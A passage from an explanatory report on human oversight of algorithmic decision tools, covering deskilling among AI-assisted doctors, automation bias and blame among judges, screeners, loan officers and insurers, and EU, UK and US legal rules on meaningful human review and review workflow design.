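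The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not measurably helped these doctors, so perhaps they paid it little attention and had little reason to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors did their last-phase colonoscopies an average of about 17 months after their first-phase ones, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

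A three-year Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues also found no decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. In procedures without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who had started with low rates did not change significantly. Ordinary learning could again explain the improvement.

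Henry and East question whether the adenoma detection rate captures the skill that matters. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), they point out that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of procedures without AI but 0.7% with it. They suggest that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura's group answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. The group thinks unmeasured differences between patients are a more likely explanation.

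### Doctors who learned with AI

Bainbridge's warning about the next generation of operators applies most directly to trainees, but the little evidence available goes against the warning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of three doctors at one Polish centre, one trained with AI and the other without it. All six doctors had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did independently and without AI.

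The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see (12.5% against 7.1%). Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that trainees learned to examine the bowel thoroughly because of the software's frequent alerts, including false ones. The AI-trained doctors did seem to take about a minute longer over the inspection, but inspection times were missing for 38% of patients.

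The result is less certain than the 6,000 patients make it look, because each group had only three doctors, and one or two unusually careful people could account for the difference. Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to a training method, they had different mentors, and the study has no record of how well they performed during training.

Randomized trials with trainees have mostly measured how much AI helps during the procedure, not what the trainee can do alone a year later. The meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which searched for trials up to May 2026, compares colonoscopies done with and without AI. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors improved with AI, but the gain did not clearly persist after the AI was removed, and the trial detected neither lasting learning nor a loss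 of skill.

### New and experienced call screeners

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compares call screeners in Allegheny County who learned the job before a risk tool was introduced with those who learned it afterwards. The study covers 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019 that staff could choose to investigate or close. Of the 76 screeners, 11 were seniors who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool's introduction, 16 were juniors who started after it, and 49 were temporary or occasional workers.

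Juniors followed the score slightly more closely. After adjustment for the details of the report, each extra point on the 20-point scale raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for seniors and 1.1 for juniors. Seniors also investigated more often at every score. The adjusted gap was nearly ten percentage points at the lowest score and about four at the highest.

The temporary workers followed the score no more closely than the seniors did, so less experience does not fully explain this pattern. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that seniors may give more weight to their own judgment and that temporary workers may use the tool too rarely to rely on it, but could not test these explanations.

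The scoring fault in the tool's early years, which lasted until February 2019, let the researchers test whether experience helped screeners correct wrong scores. Experience made no detectable difference. For reports without the mandatory label, the table shows how much more likely staff were to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when the same score was correct.

| Screener | Increase in investigations when the score was too low |
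|---|---|
| Senior | 13.8 percentage points |
| Junior | 14.8 percentage points |
| Temporary | 14.0 percentage points |

No group reliably corrected scores that were too high. The one hint of an advantage for seniors was among reports with the mandatory label, which only a supervisor could override. When the label rested on an inflated score, supervisors were about five percentage points less likely to go ahead with the investigation if a senior had handled the report. Seniors may have argued their case better, but the differences between the three groups could have been due to chance.

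These results are only weak evidence against the fear that people who learn with a tool can't tell when it is wrong, because the juniors had been in the job for less than two years when the data on wrong scores ended in July 2018. They also took the calls, had access to the county's records and entered the details of the report before the score appeared, so the tool had not taken away much of their practice.

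The comparison has other limits. Juniors had less experience of the work overall, as well as less experience working without a tool, and new and experienced staff would differ somewhat in any office. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners, which could explain why seniors investigated more. Cheng and Chouldechova also had no good measure of whether a child was in danger, so they can't say whether following the score more closely made juniors' decisions better or worse.

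### Judges and loan officers

There is very little direct evidence on whether judges and loan officers lose skill. None of the court or lending studies described so far tested how well the same people decided unaided before and after a period with a tool. Even in medicine, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* draws its evidence of lost skill from the Polish study alone, and treats it as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect.

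The Dane County trial could not have detected deskilling, because the same judges heard cases with and without the tool during the same period. If using the tool weakened their own judgment, it could have done so in both halves of the trial. Budzyń and colleagues suspect this happened in trials of colonoscopy. Judges who reject most of a tool's recommendations, as many did in Kentucky and Virginia, are presumably less likely to lose skill, because they still make up their own minds.

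In lending, the most suggestive case is the Chinese lender that hired experienced officers from other institutions when it restored human decisions. Its former officers may have lost their skill, or they may have left or moved to other work. The case does show that a firm can recover human judgment by hiring people who practised elsewhere, though this would not be possible if every lender automated its decisions at the same time.

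### If the tool stays better

A natural reply is that deskilling does no harm as long as the tool remains better than the person, just as few people worry that calculators have made them slower at long division. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' reactions to new research, summarised this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

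The reply assumes that people do better with the tool than they once did alone. This is uncertain in the Polish centres, because doctors there found adenomas less often with AI than they had before its introduction. If deskilling caused that difference, the centres were worse off even when the software was working.

Outages alone are a weak objection when the tool clearly improves accuracy. Suppose a hospital handles 1,000 cases a month with a tool that is right 95% of the time, and its doctors' unaided accuracy has fallen from 85% to 75%. If the tool is unavailable for three days, covering 100 cases, the lost skill causes about ten extra errors. Following the tool in the other 900 cases prevents about 90 errors compared with the doctors' original accuracy. The hospital is still much better off, though a long outage or one during an emergency could change that.

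A change in the type of applicant, such as the Chinese lender's move towards small businesses, is more serious because the tool keeps producing scores. A reviewer who has seen only cases sorted by the tool may not recognise that the new applicants differ from earlier ones, or know what to ask them.

Undetected faults are harder still to handle, because a reviewer who has lost skill gets a weaker warning of the fault and is less able to correct the tool's errors. In the earlier example, a fault cuts a tool's accuracy from 90% to 60%, and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time sees disagreements with the tool rise from 26% to 44% of cases. If the reviewer's accuracy has fallen to 65%, disagreements rise only from 38% to 47%. During the fault, the less accurate reviewer is right in only 55% of disagreements, compared with 73% for the reviewer with 80% accuracy.

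An institution can sometimes discover that a tool is failing without skilled reviewers. A lender can compare the tool's scores with repayments, although it may have to wait a year for enough loans to default. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when an independent evaluation found an AUC of only 0.63, a problem that routine use had not exposed. A small team with good outcome data may therefore judge a tool's overall accuracy better than hundreds of clinicians can, but it can't stop a wrong decision about a patient a doctor is seeing today.

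Outcome data are also incomplete in some of the fields where reviewers matter most. A laboratory can confirm that a growth removed during a colonoscopy was an adenoma, but growths that both the doctor and the software missed never reach the laboratory. Researchers estimate how many are missed by examining patients a second time. Orzeszko and colleagues cite an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas. If the doctors who repeat the examination depend on the same software, they will tend to miss the same growths, and the software will appear more accurate than it is.

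## Authority, blame and the legal duty of human review

A reviewer who can spot a wrong recommendation may still let it stand, because the two mistakes have different consequences for the reviewer. Suppose a tool labels a defendant high risk. If the judge releases him and he attacks someone, reporters can ask why the judge ignored the warning. If the judge detains a defendant who would have come back to court, nobody finds out, because he never gets the chance to show it.

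The personal consequences a judge expects can affect how sure the judge must be before overriding a tool. Suppose the public considers a release that ends in a crime three times as bad as a needless detention. A judge who weighed only those harms would reject a recommendation to detain if the chance that the defendant would behave exceeded 75% (3 ÷ 4). If the judge instead weighs personal trouble, and expects 20 times as much from a bad release as from a needless detention, the threshold rises to about 95% (20 ÷ 21). A judge who is 85% sure that the defendant would behave then has a reason to detain, even though release would be better for the public.

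### Recommendations as protection

A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect, because it lets the judge blame someone else if things go wrong. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tested whether a recommendation influences judges apart from the information in the score, using Kentucky's 2011 law, which made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Before the law, pretrial officers could already tell judges a defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) over the phone. The law left the risk calculation unchanged but added a recommendation for the two lower levels. If judges cared only about the information, their decisions should have stayed the same.

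Relative to high-risk defendants, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. Some of that rise could have come from judges learning the risk level, because the law also required officers and judges to discuss it, which some had perhaps not done before. Albright therefore compared defendants on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Scores ran from 0 to 24, with 13 counted as moderate and 14 as high.

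1. Before the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 6.5 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. This gap reflected the different labels and some differences in criminal record.
2. After the law, when only those below the cutoff had a recommendation, the gap was 12.7 points.
3. The increase of 6.2 points is the effect of the recommendation, if judges had always heard the risk level.
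4. Albright estimated that judges had used the level in about 80% of earlier cases. Allowing for the rest puts the effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

Only 16% of defendants just above the cutoff avoided money bail, so the recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common among these borderline cases. A second check covered people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges had little need for a tool to see that these defendants were low risk, yet the share who avoided money bail rose from 66% to about 81%.

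Albright argues that the recommendation reduced judges' liability, because if a released defendant committed a crime, some of the blame would go to the legislature that had set the cutoff. The cutoff was generous enough that about 90% of defendants qualified for the recommendation, although judges had previously released only 32% without money bail.

The results fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature, or because rejecting it required a reason, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The study is therefore stronger evidence that recommendations have an effect of their own than of why they have it.

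### Judges who use scores as cover

Judges can also choose when to cite a score to deflect blame. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges from four large urban courts in the United States and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts. Many of the judges doubted the scores but still found them useful. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, admitted citing the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Another, Judge Brown, found the score most helpful when there was no time to read the file.

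In most hearings that Esthappan watched, the judge began by saying that a validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges said "despite the [risk score]" and gave their own view of the case. Some of these overrides may have been well founded. Judge Garcia, who had complained in an earlier interview that the score did not account for weapons, detained a low-scoring defendant who had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

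In two of the four counties, judges had to stand for re-election. Several judges told Esthappan that they feared seeing a news story about a crime by someone they had released. Needless detentions received no comparable scrutiny. Overriding the tool was therefore politically risky for a judge only when it meant releasing someone with a high score.

If reviewers respond to that difference, they should correct scores that are too low more readily than scores that are too high. Allegheny County's staff did so during the scoring fault, although it was also easier for them to notice when warning signs were missing. New York judges showed the same pattern in violent felony cases, rejecting most recommendations for release and very few against it. But the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release, so fear of blame does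 not always prevent a reviewer from rejecting a high-risk label.

Esthappan's interviews can't show how often judges use scores to shield themselves from blame, and the judges may have described their own motives too favorably. But the interviews do make court records harder to interpret, because a judge who has already decided to release someone may cite a low score afterward, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the score influenced the decision.

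### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who follows a tool can still be blamed when it is wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. Like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

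Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Early news reports blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the reports overlooked the designers who left them without the right information and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

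Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Elish argues that the design of modern flight automation helps expose pilots to blame. In May 2026, however, a Paris appeals court found Air France and the manufacturer Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Newsday (2026) reported that both companies said they would appeal. Courts can therefore shift blame away from the people closest to an accident, but in this case it took 17 years.

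Elish's argument rests on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that a moral crumple zone can form but not how often. The idea applies to risk tools when a reviewer has formal authority but little else. Suppose software recommends closing a report about a child, the screener has two minutes to check it, and the child is later hurt. The agency can name the employee who approved the closure. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, that employee takes the blame without having had the knowledge or causal power that would make the blame fair.

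Albright describes blame moving from the judge to the legislature, while Elish describes it moving from the organisation to its staff. Both can happen. A recommendation protects a judge from blame only if the public knows about it and accepts its authority, and an operator who appears to have been in charge has no such protection. Either arrangement can weaken oversight, because reviewers have less reason to check a tool if they expect it to be blamed for errors, and an organisation that expects its staff to be blamed has less reason to improve the tool or give them more time.

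### Doctors who sign insurance denials

American health insurers commonly promise that a doctor will decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Patients have sued several of them, alleging that software makes the decision and the doctor merely signs it.

The case against Cigna concerns a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which flags claims where the treatment does not match a diagnosis that Cigna accepts for it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the news organisation ProPublica obtained documents showing that Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials would take about 100 hours of work, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes per case.

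Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors could have opened the file, and so caught errors, in only a small minority of cases. Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits misunderstood how the process works. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A doctor can approve denials unread whether a neural network or a simple list sorted the claims, so the dispute over that term matters less than it may seem.

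The court has not decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims. When Judge Dale Drozd ruled at the end of March 2025 on Cigna's request to dismiss the case, he had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. As Courthouse News reported, he let some plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests, because its own rules required a medical director to evaluate necessity. He dismissed their claims that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that they were still exchanging evidence in August 2026 and that the trial was then scheduled for November 30, 2027.

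The case against UnitedHealth also involves pressure to agree with a tool. The company's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the projected length. For a 20-day projection, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, a coordinator could give one patient an extra day only by taking a day from someone else. Staff with such a target might be unable to correct most wrong projections even if they recognised every one. At the Chinese lender, a target for the number of approvals was also associated with worse overrides.

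UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the magistrate judge left that question for later in the case. A judge had already dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the accompanying duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

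The magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records going back to November 2017 of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and the medical directors who make recommendations. These records could show whether staff were free to disagree with the nH Predict tool. UnitedHealth must also disclose whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, but it does not have to disclose its source code or data.

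The order also cites a US Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Doctors deferring to the program could explain the increase, but so could stricter company policy, since UnitedHealth began using the program and the subsidiary's staff at the same time.

### When a score counts as a decision

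The American cases depend heavily on what insurers promised their members. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a more general right. An organisation may not subject them to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

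A lender could try to use the word "solely" to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each of the software's decisions and then arguing that a person had decided. European data protection authorities reject this argument. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), their joint board requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

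In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice closed another gap, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

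Without this ruling, the applicant could have been left without recourse against either company. SCHUFA could say that it had not made the decision. The lender could say that a person had been involved, and it might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling concerns a score's influence rather than its accuracy. If a score predicts default very well, a careful loan officer has good reason to draw strongly on it, which makes the score more likely to count as an automated decision. Such a decision can still be lawful under the exceptions in Article 22. The ruling sets no override rate that would show the officer is independent enough of the score.

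The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22, and its rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things about someone.

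The UK rules are otherwise looser than the EU's. An organisation can generally automate significant decisions if it informs people and lets them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The Act leaves ministers to specify in regulations which kinds of involvement are meaningful, and does not itself require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

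### The EU AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a bank that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

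These duties do not yet apply because an amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

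Article 14 also names automation bias. Providers must enable reviewers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU legal rule to name a cognitive bias, and identify several problems with it.

One criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong company, or at least on only one of the companies that should bear it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training, working conditions and how it holds reviewers accountable. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to post a notice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which suggests that a notice would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that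 regulators should read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias.

A provider might satisfy the rule by showing reviewers so many warnings about the system that they begin to reject good recommendations. This would harm the deployer and people who lost a loan or a benefit because a reviewer wrongly overrode the system. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, and suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to letting machines take over decisions.

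Enforcement is also difficult. To prove automation bias, a regulator would have to show that the reviewer relied too much on the system, which usually requires knowing the right answer. For many decisions nobody can establish the right answer, and even when someone can, a single mistake would not be enough to prove bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards now being written for the Act refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers responsible.

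### American courts and state laws

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because he could not challenge a method that the company kept secret.

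The court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to let a score determine the sentence. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that include a score must also carry written warnings, for example that the method is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it unfairly rated minority offenders as higher risk.

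These requirements are easy to meet on paper. A judge can nearly always find another reason in the file for a sentence, even one that occurred to them only after they saw the score. The judges Esthappan interviewed showed how readily an official can combine a score with other reasons as the case requires. The warnings also include no guidance on how far to discount a particular score.

State legislatures have written more specific rules for health insurance. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the relevant field can deny care as medically unnecessary, though software can help with the review. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation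 from any other source. Texas goes further and bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly".

Arizona's wording comes closest to the idea of a meaningful override, because it covers how the doctor reaches the decision as well as who signs it. It would still be hard to enforce against a doctor who agreed with the software and claimed to have thought about it. California's law sets no minimum time per case. State laws also do not cover every patient, since federal law governs many employers' health plans and the private Medicare plans in the UnitedHealth case. Federal Medicare rules separately require a physician or another suitable professional to review denials based on medical necessity.

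### Does requiring a reviewer help?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the best-known case against relying on rules that require human oversight. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. The others either stressed that officials should keep their discretion or asked for meaningful human involvement.

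Green argues that all three approaches fail because people can't reliably do the job these policies give them, as most research shows. As a result, Green argues, a rule that permits an algorithm as long as a person has the final say makes a faulty tool look safe. It also lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to the employee at the end of the process, much as Elish describes.

The first claim is too strong if it means that no reviewer can catch errors. Allegheny County's staff investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low, and about 10% of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did better than the tool. The claim is much better supported as an objection to assuming that every reviewer is good enough. None of the three legal approaches would distinguish the judges who did better than the tool from the rest.

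An experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, supports part of the second claim. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high school students had done in a maths test. Participants chose between estimates from a statistical model and from another person, knowing the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the chosen estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it first.

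| | Estimate was final | Participant could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the other person | 66% | 73% |
| Average error in the submitted prediction (percentile points) | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence in the predictions (out of 100) | 41 | 48 |

Being able to adjust the model's estimates made people more willing to use it and more confident in the results, but their predictions were slightly worse. They adjusted the least accurate estimates less often than the others (60% versus 64%), and made smaller changes when they did. Even so, most participants thought a person should almost always monitor algorithms that make important decisions.

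The loss of accuracy was small, and the participants had no expertise and saw only the student profiles that the model used. A judge or doctor with facts the model lacks might do better. The finding about uptake may apply more widely, because it doesn't depend on the participants' skill. If an agency's managers feel the same reassurance, they could adopt a tool because a person will check it, without asking whether that person is able to. But the experiment tested individuals choosing between two sources of advice, so it is only indirect evidence about how agencies decide.

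Green proposes that the law require proof that human oversight works. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to write a report justifying the algorithm's use, with evidence that the planned form of oversight is effective. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the report. By comparison, Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to describe their oversight measures before they start, which they could do without testing them.

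Regulators have begun to ask for evidence of this kind. In 2026 the EDPS published a checklist for EU institutions, which is only guidance. It covers whether reviewers have the authority to suspend a system and whether the institution logs their decisions. According to DLA Piper, it also treats oversight as measurable, with indicators such as error-detection rates.

Green's proposal also puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the tool, so the old process continues unless the agency has good evidence. That default is sensible when the tool is unreliable, but harder to defend when the tool has clearly outperformed unaided staff, as the American car lender's software did, because staff would keep making errors that the tool would have prevented. Green's test partly addresses this problem, since the agency also has to show that the algorithm improves human decisions. But a tool that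 does better alone than with a reviewer could still fail the test, and the agency would then have to choose between an unaided person and a machine that nobody checks.

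## Workflows that keep the reviewer's judgment independent

Green proposes requiring agencies to prove that their human oversight works. An agency facing that requirement could start with how it presents cases to reviewers. It controls what they see, in what order, and how much effort it takes to disagree. Changing any of these can raise the catch rate, or it can merely raise the override rate by making reviewers more likely to object to good and bad recommendations alike.

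With an accurate tool, that readiness can introduce more errors than it prevents. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a new workflow raises both the catch rate and the false-override rate by five percentage points. Reviewers then stop five more errors but overturn 45 more correct recommendations.

### Deciding before seeing the score

In judgment-first review, the reviewer records a provisional decision before seeing the tool's recommendation, then makes the final decision. When the recommendation appears, the reviewer has already searched the file and has some evidence to weigh against the score. *Believing or doubting*, an article from France's data protection authority (CNIL), describes a study in which the quality of advice affected people's diagnoses whether it came from AI or from a person. CNIL suggests that participants may have followed the advice because they had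 no chance to form a view first, rather than because they deferred to the algorithm.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify abnormalities in X-rays and showed them the AI's findings either at the start or only after a provisional decision. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first did not lengthen the task, but it seems to have made the radiologists more attached to their own answers and no better at recognising the AI's errors.

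The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment also answered before seeing a language model's advice. When the advice contradicted a correct answer, the doctors kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases. Recording an answer first therefore gives some protection, though the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice before answering.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German study in which software alerted radiologists if they cleared a mammogram it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests. Because radiologists chose when to use it, the two groups of women may have differed. The software also labelled clearly normal scans in advance, so radiologists did not decide first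 on those.

Judgment-first review fails when the first judgment is a formality. A loan officer who knows that the score is one click away can enter "approve" for everyone and consider each application only after seeing its score. The lender could detect this by checking whether the provisional decisions are better than guesses.

### Access to the raw record

A reviewer who sees only the score can judge whether it looks odd, but can't find the fact that makes it wrong. Call screeners in Allegheny County could correct scores that were too low, partly because they could still find the missing facts in the county's records. But a full record contains far more than anyone can read closely.

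*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment with an Asian microloan company that varied how much information evaluators saw. Some saw 12 common facts about each applicant, such as income and payment history. Others saw about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and the kinds of places the applicant visited. The experiment also varied whether evaluators worked with a machine-learning model and whether they saw the reasons for its predictions. The default rates below come from *Better together: How AI plus people improves some decision-making* (2025), an article from Arizona State University, where Tian Lu works.

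| Who made the decision | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Evaluators, before the company used AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone, with the larger set of facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone, with the larger set of facts | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the larger set of facts, the AI's advice and its reasons | 3.1% |

Evaluators improved on the model only when they had both the extra facts and the reasons. Lu and Zhang report that this combination led evaluators to think again and to connect new facts with others they had overlooked, some of which exposed the model's mistakes. The combination also reduced a gender gap. The model relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men.

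A default rate covers only loans that the company made, so a cautious evaluator can lower it by rejecting more applicants, including good ones. The figures are therefore better evidence of safer lending than of evaluators catching a larger share of would-be defaulters. The larger record also intrudes on borrowers' privacy, because it included hospital visits and purchases of alcohol and tobacco. A bank could have trouble justifying that intrusion as a safeguard for borrowers.

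Reviewers can also use the score's inputs to decide where to look further. The loan officers Liu studied did this when they noticed a striking figure in the file and asked the borrower about it.

Raw records can become less informative over time. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his research, describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the share written with a language model varied. When 15% to 30% of applicants used one, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers without any effect on defaults. When 60% to 75% did, the applications sounded alike, and the evaluators put in less effort and made worse decisions.

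### Showing the tool's reasons

A list of reasons lets the reviewer compare the tool's account of a case with the case itself. The most informative field test is by Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*. Evaluators at work on loan applications went through three steps:

1. They read either limited or rich information about the applicant and made an independent decision.
2. They received the algorithm's recommendation, either with or without the main reasons for it.
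3. They made the final decision.

The final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, counting both correct approvals and correct denials. The algorithm was already highly accurate, as Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, so following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from relatively few cases in which evaluators corrected a mistake.

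Showing the reasons did not substantially increase how often evaluators disagreed with the tool, but it made their overrides more accurate. If people override equally often and more of those overrides are right, the catch rate rises and the false-override rate falls.

Most of the benefit came from what Wang and colleagues call self-contradiction, where the algorithm's stated reasons do not fit together. For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant and list a high income and a clean repayment record among its main reasons. Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more in such cases, and their disagreements were much more likely to improve the decision. Evaluators whose way of deciding differed from the algorithm's also disagreed with it more often, but this did not improve their decisions. Beyond a certain point, more disagreement made decisions worse.

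According to Lu, the corrections mainly led to approvals for good applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, without a significant increase in risky approvals. Disclosure raised the benefit of working with the algorithm when evaluators had rich information, but lowered it when they had little. Every evaluator decided before seeing the recommendation, so the experiment can't show how the same reasons would affect someone who sees it immediately.

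Online experiments have often found that explanations make people more likely to accept advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law school admission questions with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice, which lowers the catch rate and the false-override rate. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, the most detailed display also led people to reject good advice less often, and perhaps to catch fewer errors.

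These results are compatible with Lu's if reasons help only when the reviewer can check them against something. A person with 12 facts has little basis for doubting a plausible explanation, while a person with 70 may find a fact that contradicts it. This is an inference from the pattern of results, but Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found some support for it in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In their maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze unaided.

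The content of an explanation matters too. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* compares a standard type of explanation, which shows how much each input influenced a prediction, with one that highlights information likely to add to what the person already knows. The second type reduced errors more in an experiment on detecting faked videos.

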